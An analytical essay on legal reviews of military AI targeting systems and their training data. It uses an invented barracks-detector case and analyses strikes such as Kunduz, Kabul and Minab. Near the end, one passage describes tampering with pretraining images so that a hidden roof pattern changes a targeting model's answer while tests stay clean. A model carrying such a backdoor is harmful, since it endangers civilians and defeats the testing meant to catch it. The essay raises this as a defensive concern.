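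### Lavender, Gospel and conditions of use

Assaad and Dorsey raise the more basic objection that a system can pass a review and still contribute to unlawful attacks. They think Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the difficulty comes less from the design of these systems than from how forces use them in targeting. The systems produce so many targets so quickly that complying with the law becomes harder, and a review limited to whether some lawful use exists would not cover this.

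The same objection applies to a dataset review. Even if the barracks detector is carefully trained and flags only 1 per cent of hospitals, analysts with a few seconds for each entry may pass those hospitals on to strike planners. More hard negatives would reduce the number of hospitals on the list but would not give the analysts more time.

A review can do more than approve or reject a weapon. Because Article 36 covers weapons whose use would be prohibited in only "some" circumstances, as well as in all, Buchan argues that reviewers should attach conditions, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Australia's guide allows a reviewer to find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed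 on firm ground in good weather, but poorly at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist for restricting the vehicle to the conditions in which it works well.

Buchan applies the same reasoning to the Where's Daddy? system, which follows people home and so creates an obvious risk to their families and neighbours. He thinks a review must warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. The review should also make them consider waiting until fewer civilians are present, or using a smaller munition.

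A reviewer could base the conditions for approving the barracks detector on its training and test data. The reviewer might limit its use to the coast, where the test included 300 hospitals, and to the camera that took the training images. The approval might also require analysts to check every flagged building against a current hospital register, and it might cap the number of buildings each analyst handles in a shift. The cap would address the problem of volume that Assaad and Dorsey describe.

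This answers part of the objection. If an army plans from the start to process hundreds of targets a day with brief checks, that is the expected use, and the reviewer has to assess it rather than exclude it as misuse. But a condition works only if commanders follow it, and the lawyer who wrote it may never learn that they have stopped. Outsiders are unlikely to find out either, because reviews are usually secret. Lewis also notes that, according to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted the article, a state's finding that a weapon is lawful does not bind anyone internationally. A review can set limits on how a force uses a detector, but commanders still have to comply with the law in each attack.

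### The UN talks

States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Their Group of Governmental Experts finished a three-year mandate on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a report by consensus. The report contains elements for a possible agreement but is not a treaty. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A United Nations transcript from the following week, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

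On 21 November 2026, states agreed to work towards an international agreement to regulate autonomous weapons. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most favoured a legally binding agreement, but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's earlier working draft of 18 December 2025, does mention data, stating that countries should take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias as far as possible, "including bias in data sets". It does not define bias or set a standard for how many hospitals a dataset should contain. The draft calls separately for legal reviews but does not say that reviewers should examine data. It also calls for a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.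 The retrained barracks detector could meet that description at the lower threshold if it were part of an autonomous weapon.

The wording changed during the final week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explained that the draft now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were too ambiguous. Applied to modifications, "material" would bring the text close to Buchan's test. Armenia welcomed that the draft still included legal reviews and safeguards on bias, but did not mention datasets. Citations of an international commitment on training data should therefore quote the report as adopted, not the December draft.

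The December draft has limited force because it mostly uses "should" for these measures and presents them as additions to states' legal obligations. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to delete the words that separate the measures from legal duties, so that the measures could become binding rules. The draft also covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September the chair explained that the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with that capability would be covered even if it was designed mainly for another purpose, but a system like Gospel, which only proposes targets to people, would not.

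A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, recorded many reservations shortly before the group adopted its report. Among other things, Türkiye expects each state to conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and it does not accept that the report requires anyone to share training datasets. A state that buys a foreign detector will still have to use the purchase contract to secure access to the training data.

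## Reviewing a targeting dataset step by step

A reviewer with access to the training records must decide what to read first and what would count against the system. The table gives one workable order. It starts with the intended use, because a count of the hospitals in the dataset means little until the reviewer knows where the army will use the detector. New tests come late, because the reviewer can learn from the records where they are most needed.

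| Step | Document needed | Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use and place | Signed statement of intended use | Where, with which sensor, and what happens to a flagged building? | "All environments", or no figure for the analysts' workload |
| 2. Obtain the data record | List of all sites and images, with source, coordinates, date and role in training or testing | Do the totals match a list of real places? | Counts of images but no list of sites |
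| 3. Check classes and label dates | Annotators' instructions, and the evidence for each label | Which protected objects have their own label, and was it true on the date of the photograph? | One label for everything civilian, or old map labels on new photographs |
| 4. Read the mining log | Log of every round | Were there hospitals in the pool, and who checked the false alarms? | A pool without towns, or a missing round |
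| 5. Compare class balance with the base rate | Class proportions in training and testing, and an estimate for the area of use | What does a score mean there? | A precision figure without the share of targets |
| 6. Examine errors by protected class | Test report that counts sites | How many hospitals, schools and places of worship did the model flag in each region? | A single overall false positive rate |
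| 7. Order independent tests | Test plan fixed in advance | Do new sites confirm the supplier's results? | A supplier who chooses the test sites |
| 8. Decide and attach conditions | Written decision that lists every gap | What would close each gap? | A condition that relies on staff or registers the army does not have |

Correcting the training data means retraining the model, so the supplier's existing test results apply to a version that the army will never use. Collecting all the corrections from steps 2 to 6 first saves time, because the model then needs retraining only once before the independent tests.

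### An invented file

Suppose an army wants to buy a barracks detector for decision support. All figures in this example are invented. The statement of use lists three regions (a coast, a highland area and a river delta) and one sensor, a satellite camera with half-metre pixels. Six analysts will check every flagged building, and the army will accept a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent for each class of protected object. The supplier also says in its brochure that the same model can guide an armed drone, and the army says it may want this later.

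In step 2, the supplier provides a list of sites. The reviewer counts the hospitals listed in each region and compares the totals with a hospital register.

| | Coast | Highlands | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals on the register | 1,240 | 130 | 85 |
| Barracks in the training data | 350 | 90 | 60 |
| Hospitals in the training data | 480 | 18 | 0 |
| Hospitals in the supplier's test | 310 | 45 | 0 |
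| Test hospitals flagged | 0 | 2 | – |
| Upper bound on the true rate | 1.0% | 13% | – |

In the delta, the model has learned from 60 local barracks and no local hospitals, so it has had little chance to learn the difference. On the coast, where the data looks much better, the reviewer compares coordinates and finds that 62 of the 310 test hospitals are also in the training data. Without them, the test covers 248 hospitals and the upper bound rises to 1.2 per cent, just over the army's limit.

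Two records are missing. The supplier built the detector on another company's general image model, and that company does not disclose the model's training images. There is also no log for the second round of mining.

#### Labels and negatives

The annotators' instructions have separate labels for hospitals, schools and places of worship, which is a good start, but all 210 places of worship in the training data are churches, and most places of worship on the coast are mosques. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) give a similar example in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in which Western building styles, such as those of churches, represent all civilian objects. The reviewer has to look at some of the pictures to find this problem, because the list of classes doesn't show it. The supplier agrees to add pictures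 of mosques from the region.

Sixty of the 500 barracks labels come from a 2014 map, but the photographs are from 2025. Analysts check all 60 and find that three of the buildings are now schools and one is a clinic. The supplier relabels all four as negatives.

The mining log and the data record together show where the negatives came from.

| Source of negatives | Number | Hospitals among them | Record |
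|---|---|---|---|
| Random buildings | 20,000 sites | 60 | Complete |
| Registers of protected sites | 1,100 sites | 360 | Complete |
| Mining, round 1 | 600 sites | 78 | Complete |
| Mining, round 2 | 600 images | Unknown | Missing |
| Computer renderings | 1,500 images | 1,500 | Complete |

The engineer who ran the second round has left the company, and nobody kept the coordinates. Some of those 600 images may show unlabelled barracks, or hospitals that the reviewer is about to use in a new test. The supplier could try to work out the locations, but chooses to drop the images and retrain. This may make the model less accurate, and the independent tests will show whether it is still good enough.

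The renderings have to go too, because they all show hospitals while every barracks in the dataset is a photograph.

#### Scores and workload

Half of the training images show barracks. The army's intelligence staff estimate that about 200 of the 400,000 buildings on the coast are barracks, or one in 2,000. The supplier reports a recall of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent at a threshold of 0.99. It also advertises a precision of 99.9 per cent, which is correct for a test set that is half barracks. On the coast, the detector would flag about 140 barracks and 400 civilian buildings, for a precision of 26 per cent.

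The screen shows each score as a percentage, so a building at the threshold appears as "99%". If the scores are calibrated to the training set, the building's real chance of being a barracks is about 5%. The reviewer asks the supplier to remove the percentage.

The same calculation shows that six analysts can't keep up with the schedule in the statement of use, which allows 15 minutes for each flagged building and plans a search of the whole coast every day. One search produces about 540 entries, which would take 135 hours to check. The analysts have only 48 hours between them in a day, or just over five minutes per building. The army agrees to search once a week instead.

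#### Errors and new tests

The supplier's report has few figures for protected objects other than hospitals. The model flagged one of the 120 schools covered on the coast, so the true rate could be as high as 3.9 per cent. The report has no results for places of worship or for the delta.

The reviewer asks the army's own test centre to choose new sites from the registers, leaving out every site on the supplier's list. On the coast, 512 hospitals remain, which is enough for a test on 473 that would meet the 1 per cent limit with no more than one error. In the highlands only 67 remain, and even a test with no errors would leave an upper bound of 4.4 per cent. The reviewer orders the highland test anyway, because a bad result would still be informative.

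| Test of the retrained model | Sites | Errors allowed | Flagged | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, hospitals | 473 | 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Coast, schools | 473 | 1 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Coast, places of worship | 299 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Highlands, hospitals | 67 | – | 5 | 15% |

The model also found 66 of 100 new barracks on the coast, above the minimum of 60 that the reviewer had set in advance.

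#### The decision

The reviewer approves the detector for decision support on the coast. The written decision deals with each remaining gap separately.

| Gap | Result | What the decision says |
|---|---|---|
| Some coastal hospitals will still reach the list | Condition | Analysts compare every flagged building with a register less than 30 days old |
| Three in four flagged buildings are civilian | Condition | One search a week, 15 minutes per building, no percentage on the screen |
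| Nobody can inspect the general model's training images | Condition | The supplier reports any change to that model, and the army repeats the tests |
| No hospitals from the delta | Further test | No use there until the supplier adds local hospitals and the test centre tests the model on others |
| Five of 67 highland hospitals flagged | Refusal | No use in the highlands |
| Armed drone | Refusal | No use without an analyst, since every test assumed that one would check the result |

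The highlands need more than the register check used on the coast. The coastal register is updated every month, but the highland one is two years old and many clinics have moved since the fighting began, so a condition that relies on it may not protect them.

A commander could fairly object that analysts who search the highlands by eye also mistake clinics for barracks. If they do so more often than the detector, rejecting the detector would not protect anyone. The army could test this by giving analysts the same 67 hospitals mixed with barracks and counting their mistakes. Until it does, the only evidence in the file is the detector's poor result, and nobody knows which method is safer.

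The file doesn't show whether the detector would flag hospitals in the delta. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that states should have to prove before deployment that a targeting system can work within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. The reviewer follows that rule here and counts the missing evidence against the detector.

### What official instruments ask about data

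The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) supports several of these steps, though it does not set out a dataset review. It requires data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which gives a reviewer good grounds to demand the list of sites in step 2. Before formal development of most autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they must verify that someone will monitor changes in the system's surroundings, its data inputs and how forces use it.

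The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms on new input data, which would help if a detector kept flagging a type of clinic that was missing from its training set. After the first operational tests, it requires any change to be tested to show that critical safety features have not degraded. A weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Moving an autonomous weapon with this detector from the coast to the highlands could well require new approval.

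The directive sets no minimum number of hospitals and no maximum error rate. It leaves standards for realistic operational testing, including data collection, to the department's director of operational testing, and guidance on testing AI to its chief digital and AI officer. A reviewer also needs the current versions of those documents. The directive addresses the tension between safety and usefulness by explaining that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target. The coastal test sets a minimum recall for the same reason, so that a system cannot pass by never identifying a target.

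The directive's largest gap is that, like the American policy on legal reviews, it covers only weapon systems, so a standalone program that lists suspected barracks could fall outside it. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may use software to point out potential targets to an operator, but does not require the senior review for them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

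The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could weaken reviews and increase the risk of civilian harm and friendly fire. He also asked what would protect people from autonomous weapons and from bad recommendations by decision-support systems.

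The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill with an uncertain future and a shorter House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. An American reviewer should record which text applied on the day of the review, as with the Law of War Manual.

Other documents are useful at different steps. The United Kingdom's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, covers AI across defence, so it applies to a targeting aid even if the aid is not a weapon. Australia's 2024 guide, with its conditions on use, is most helpful in step 8. The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews dates from 2006, before armies had detectors of this kind, and was not written with training data in mind. But reviewers who follow it look for evidence of a weapon's technical performance, including the accuracy of its targeting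 mechanism, and error rates on hospitals are evidence of that sort.

A reviewer should check for later editions of all three before citing them. Newer advice may also be available in *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which Goussac, Liivoja and four other lawyers were preparing when they wrote for the Lieber Institute in 2025.

### What researchers recommend

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) comes closest to recommending a dataset review. It calls weapons reviews essential points for checking that a dataset represents the place where forces will use the system. Reviewers could also test whether results differ between groups of people, or require training data from several settings. The study recommends that states build expertise on bias among the people who buy military AI, and say publicly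 what the law requires them to do about bias.

These recommendations draw on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop of 15 experts in February 2025, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements. In one hypothetical case at the workshop, loitering munitions searched for weapons stores and temporary command centres by their shape, layout and building materials. Participants warned that developers might overlook regional building styles and that a system could mistake local religious gatherings around a building for enemy activity. They considered temporary command centres riskier targets than weapons stores because such buildings are military only by use. Most of the experts would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and keep the weapons out of populated areas.

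Bruun and Bo define bias as systematic unfairness towards individuals or groups of people. Most governments that have raised the issue are concerned with this kind of bias, but the definition is too narrow for a dataset review. A detector that flagged 8 per cent of hospitals in every region might not count as biased, because it would treat all communities equally. Blanchard and Bruun also describe a neutral definition, under which bias is any skew in a system's performance, such as a self-driving car driving better in London because it was trained there. That definition covers every systematic error on protected objects, whether or not it affects one group more than another.

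Even a well-chosen dataset will not prevent every failure. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) explains that an autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects in use are complete, accurate and similar to the data from its development. This is difficult in war, where conditions are harsh and changeable and people try to deceive the system. Holland Michel concludes that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. SIPRI's study also states that nobody can remove bias entirely, but it puts more weight on representative data and limits on use.

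If Holland Michel is right, the review should continue after the approval. The coastal decision should also require analysts to report how many registered hospitals each weekly search flags. If a search flagged 13 or more of the 1,240 hospitals on the register, the observed rate would exceed the 1 per cent limit, and the army would stop using the detector until someone had found the cause. This check would miss a makeshift clinic that wasn't on the register, so analysts should also report any flagged building that later proves to be medical.

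*Bytes and Battles* (2024), by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, was published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It presents data handling as a point where governments can intervene, and draws on civilian experience such as European data protection law. It lists eleven practices, from collecting and labelling data to storing, transferring, archiving and deleting it. Most of SIPRI's advice about data concerns what a dataset contains, whereas this list also covers what happens to the dataset afterwards. In the invented file, the mining round was missing because of a failure of archiving, which more representative data would not have prevented.

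The two approaches can conflict. SIPRI's study favours local data but warns that collecting them may mean more surveillance of the people who live there. Afina and Grand-Clément note that privacy law sometimes requires deletion, yet deleting an image also removes evidence that a later reviewer might need. For buildings, a developer can usually satisfy both concerns. A satellite photograph of a hospital roof shows almost nothing about any patient, so there is little reason to delete it. Drone video of people entering the hospital is more sensitive, so a developer could delete it but keep the coordinates, date, label and a note of the evidence.

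### Secret and proprietary records

A supplier may refuse to hand over its data because the data are valuable, and an intelligence agency may refuse because the images would reveal what its satellites can see. Some government officials told SIPRI's researchers that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states would insist on this.

Independent testing can replace part of the record. Testers can measure the error rate for hospitals without seeing any training images, and for the version and region tested, that rate is better evidence than a description of the dataset. Testing can also reveal some shortcuts, for instance if scores change when a tester edits the ground around a building.

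It is much harder to show that the test is fair. If the supplier keeps its list of training sites secret, some of the test hospitals may be in the training data without the reviewer knowing, as 62 were in the invented file. New photographs of the same hospitals do not solve this, because the model may recognise the buildings. The supplier and the reviewer can instead give their lists of coordinates to someone they both trust, who reports only which sites overlap. An intelligence agency could allow the same check inside a secure room.

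Testing also does not show whether the labels are based on good evidence, and it does not explain errors after they happen. SIPRI's study argues that access to training data helps investigators find the cause of harm and possibly establish who was responsible. It also says that operators should know what the training data represent, how annotators labelled them and how the system performed in tests. A supplier can summarise much of this information without disclosing its images.

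The reviewer needs access to the supplier's records even after the sale. Goussac and Liivoja point out that buying some military AI is more like buying a service than buying goods, because suppliers keep changing it. If the contract provided for only one delivery of records, they would be out of date once the supplier changed the model. The contract should require a new data record and mining log with every update.

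### Lawyers without technical staff

Lawyers usually write weapons reviews, and few could tell from a mining log that the pool contained no hospitals. Goussac and Liivoja describe the legal review as one part of a wider decision, alongside technical, operational and ethical advice. They add that if the lawyers find a system's expected use unlawful, this should override any advice to use it. But lawyers are unlikely to find a detector's expected use unlawful unless someone explains the data to them. SIPRI's study recommends training everyone involved in weapons reviews to recognise bias, and adding specialists to the teams that develop and buy these systems.

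The United States has been losing some of the relevant expertise. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. According to the same report, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

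A test centre can take over much of the technical work. A lawyer can read that a detector flagged five of 67 hospitals without understanding neural networks. But the lawyer still has to help decide which objects to test, what error rate to accept and whether a register check is a precaution the army can take in practice. These choices determine whether the detector passes, and an engineer who makes them alone is making legal decisions. The review team also needs at least one engineer who does not work for the supplier, because a lawyer alone would probably not notice that test sites had leaked into the training data.

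The test should include the analysts. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a model can do well on a fixed benchmark but behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its results under pressure. They believe testing must cover the model together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work.

For the coastal detector, a tester could secretly add 50 known hospitals to the exercise version of the weekly list and count how many the analysts accept as barracks. The hospitals should look like barracks, since the detector is likely to flag those. If the analysts accept four, their check removes 92 per cent of such errors, although with only 50 cases the true share they miss could be as high as 17 per cent. Repeating the exercise with five minutes per building instead of 15 would show how much the weekly limit matters. Analysts will probably do better in the exercise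 than in war, because an exercise cannot reproduce the strain of a real campaign.

### Pretraining data that no buyer can inspect

Many military systems now build on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that private companies have trained on huge collections of text or images. A developer then adapts the model with a much smaller set of examples. In the invented file, the supplier could list its own 500 barracks, but neither it nor the army could find out which images the foundation model had trained on. Such cases may become more common, since the June memorandum, as quoted in Gallego's letter, calls on the Pentagon to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies".

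Language models raise the same problem. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States used them to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that adoption has far outpaced testing for real-world risks. The companies that develop these models mostly set their own safety standards, and they do not base release decisions on tests of international law or military decision support. A buyer who relies on a company's safety report may therefore learn a good deal about other dangers but not whether the model mistakes hospitals for targets.

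Training data that the reviewer has not seen can introduce unwanted associations into a targeting system. SIPRI's study gives the example of news coverage that shows dark-skinned terrorists more often than white ones, which could make a model more likely to identify black people as threats. A general image model might also have learned to associate mosques with armed groups from the captions of news photographs.

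Without seeing the pretraining data, a tester can check whether the model associates minarets with barracks. The tester edits the minaret out of photographs of walled compounds and compares the barracks scores before and after, using an equally large edit elsewhere in each photograph as a control. If the scores are consistently higher with the minaret, the developers can add images of mosques as negatives and repeat the test on new sites. This method detects only associations that somebody has thought to test.

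The open-set test described earlier becomes less reliable. If the general model saw thousands of boarding schools in pretraining, leaving them out of the detector's own training data does not make them new to the detector. The test may then overstate how well the detector handles types of building that were in neither set.

Deliberate tampering is the hardest case. Someone who planted images in the pretraining data could train a model to change its answer when an image contains a particular pattern, such as an arrangement of coloured panels on a roof. The model would behave normally in every test without the pattern, and there are too many possible patterns to test them all. Inspecting the data might reveal the tampering, but that requires access. Approval should therefore not depend on the model alone. On the coast, the analysts and the register could still prevent a tampered score from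 leading to a strike, which is another reason to refuse the armed drone.

The army could also ask whether it needs the general model. Finding barracks in satellite photographs is a narrow task, and the supplier could train a second detector from scratch, using only images on its list. The army would then compare both detectors on the same tests. If the second finds nearly as many barracks and flags no more hospitals as barracks, the army can choose it and be able to inspect its training data. If the second does much worse, the army will know how much performance it would give up for a complete record of the training data.

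## Tracing strikes on civilian sites to errors in data

A dataset review tries to predict mistakes, but investigators can also work backward from a mistaken strike to find out whether an error in the data caused it. They have to identify the cause before choosing a remedy, because better training images would have prevented some mistakes about civilian sites but not others.

| Cause | What happened | Could hard negatives have prevented it? |
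|---|---|---|
| Image misclassified | A model scored a civilian object as a military one | Yes, if the two look different to the sensor |
| Stored label out of date | A database still listed the site under a former use | No, unless a model also checked a current image |
| Behaviour misread | Someone took an ordinary activity for a hostile one | Only if a model judged the activity |
| Coordinates or communication wrong | The attack went to the wrong place, or a warning never arrived | No |
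| Human decision overrode good information | Someone had the right information or a valid warning and went ahead | No |

An investigator can sort a strike into these causes as follows:

1. Compare the place the weapon hit with the place the commander meant to hit. If they differ, examine the coordinates, the messages and the weapon itself.
2. If they match, find the earliest record that treated the site as a target. Note whether it relied on a new image, a stored label or someone's behaviour.
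3. Establish what the site was on the date of that record. A label that was correct then has gone out of date, while one that was never correct was a mistake from the start.
4. List every person and system that held the correct information, and trace how far it travelled. If it never reached the decision-maker, communication failed. If it did, someone overrode it.
5. If a recognition model took part, run the same version on the original image. If the score is below the threshold in use at the time, the model did not flag the site and hard negatives would have changed nothing.
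6. For each error, ask whether the strike would have gone ahead without it. Mark each answer as an official finding, a press report or an inference.

Many strikes have several causes. Suppose the barracks detector flags a hospital, and the analyst checks it against a register that someone forgot to update. The misclassification and the outdated register both belong in the record because correcting either one would have prevented the strike.

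### Kunduz, Kabul and the World Central Kitchen convoy

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew was looking for a different building several hundred metres away, which it believed the Taliban held. The aircraft had left its planned course to avoid a missile threat, and the coordinates it had received pointed its sensors at an open field. The crew then looked nearby for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved back, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew continued to rely on the description.

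The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list. Headquarters had the list and received the hospital's coordinates before the attack, but did not notice the match. The main causes were therefore wrong coordinates and failed communication, followed by people misidentifying the hospital by sight. The published findings do not describe a recognition model, so there was nothing for hard negatives to correct. A program that compared every set of coordinates with the no-strike list could have caught the error without analyzing images.

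Before the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American analysts misread a driver's behaviour. They had intelligence about a planned attack using a white Toyota, and they followed one for about eight hours. They mistook the water containers its driver was loading for explosives. The driver worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication.

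Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes the Kunduz strike to confirmation bias as well. This is an interpretation, but it fits the way the crew held to the verbal description. Just Security suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged the car in Kabul. It suggests the same about an Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and three girls after their family had also loaded water jugs. Both suggestions are speculation because, as Just Security acknowledges, outsiders cannot know how the targets were chosen.

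If a model had been classifying activity in Kabul, clips of people loading water, groceries and cooking gas would have been natural hard negatives. They would have helped only if water containers looked different from containers of explosives in the footage, which is doubtful from a drone's height. The analysts also misinterpreted hours of other evidence, such as where the driver had been.

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars of a World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza one after another, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli armed forces. Four days later the Israeli military published its inquiry, attributing the strikes to mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and a breach of its own operating procedures. Soldiers had seen gunmen near the aid trucks and wrongly concluded that the gunmen had got into the cars. According to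 the military, the unit did not know that the cars belonged to the charity, and the logos on their roofs were not visible to the drone's camera at night.

Under the table's categories, soldiers misread behaviour, information about the convoy did not reach them, and officers broke rules that should have stopped the attack. In its account, the military does not name recognition software as a cause. Daylight pictures of marked aid vehicles would not have helped, because the markings were not visible to the night camera. A list of approved convoys on the drone operator's screen, with their routes and times, would have been more useful.

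### Minab

The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is harder to classify because the United States has not published its inquiry. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that two American cruise missiles hit the school and that 157 people died, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media give a higher toll.

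The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. If that is right, the error was in choosing the target. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

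Most accounts trace that choice to an old record. Human Rights Watch (2026) cited a report that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The school had once been part of a naval base.

The UN mission gives a partly different account. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. Both accounts could be true, since a record listing the site as a Guard facility would have made a report of a commander there more believable, but that connection is a guess. The mission also judged that the failure to update and check the intelligence was reckless, not just negligent.

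The change of use was visible from above. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears in images from 2017. In 2022 new walls went up around what is now a medical clinic in the same complex. The change was therefore easier to detect than the conversion of a barracks into a hospital with no alterations to the exterior.

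The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that an intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019 but that the note went unseen because the systems involved did not communicate. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cited sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed separate database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were built into the software that the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

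According to these reports, the Minab strike had three causes: an out-of-date label, a correction that never reached the database, and a decision to ignore a warning. The commanders apparently knew that records were old, but that does not mean they knew this site was a school. All three findings depend heavily on unnamed sources.

AI's role is not established. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, notes that senior officials have said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to help identify priority targets in the campaign as a whole. According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the war's first day. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

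If Maven did recommend the school because of its label in the database, hard negatives for a barracks detector would not have prevented the strike, because training on more pictures of schools does not correct a database entry. A model that compares old and new images of each listed site might have helped. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers who notice something odd about a target would normally ask for such a comparison, but that it was unclear whether anyone had.

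A model of this kind needs its own hard negatives, because military compounds also get new walls and gates. If the model flagged every new wall or gate, analysts would get so many alerts that they would stop reading them. Its training set should include former bases that became schools or clinics, and bases with similar building work that stayed in military use.

### Faulty process or faster errors

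Commentators disagree about what can be learned about AI from the Minab strike. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled and checked target lists over many years. They said the compound was a fixed site selected long in advance, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

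Crootof also blames the targeting process, and argues that whether it included AI is the wrong thing to focus on. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but the current leadership dismantled the programme. Crootof considers the strike the kind of mistake that this work was meant to prevent.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, accept that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but argue that it turns old records into strikes faster than people can verify them. When a list took hours to prepare, someone had time to ask how old an entry was. When software produces it in minutes, on a screen that hides where each entry came from, people tend to approve what they see. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026)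 adds that calling the strike "human error" considers only the final decision and overlooks how software may have shaped the choices before it. It concludes that the legal duty to verify a target extends to checking the software's reliability.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Crootof agrees that AI spreads the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed, and Woodcock and Dorsey agree that the neglect of target records began with people. They cite a former DIA analyst who said in a documentary that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went much longer without review. The analyst added that most of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran had never been fully developed.

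The two explanations differ on whether anyone would have checked the school if the list had been shorter or produced more slowly. The reported alerts favour Crootof's explanation, because the software had displayed the reason for doubt and commanders set it aside. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, which favours Woodcock and Dorsey's explanation. But a rush at the start of a war can produce the same behaviour with paper lists.

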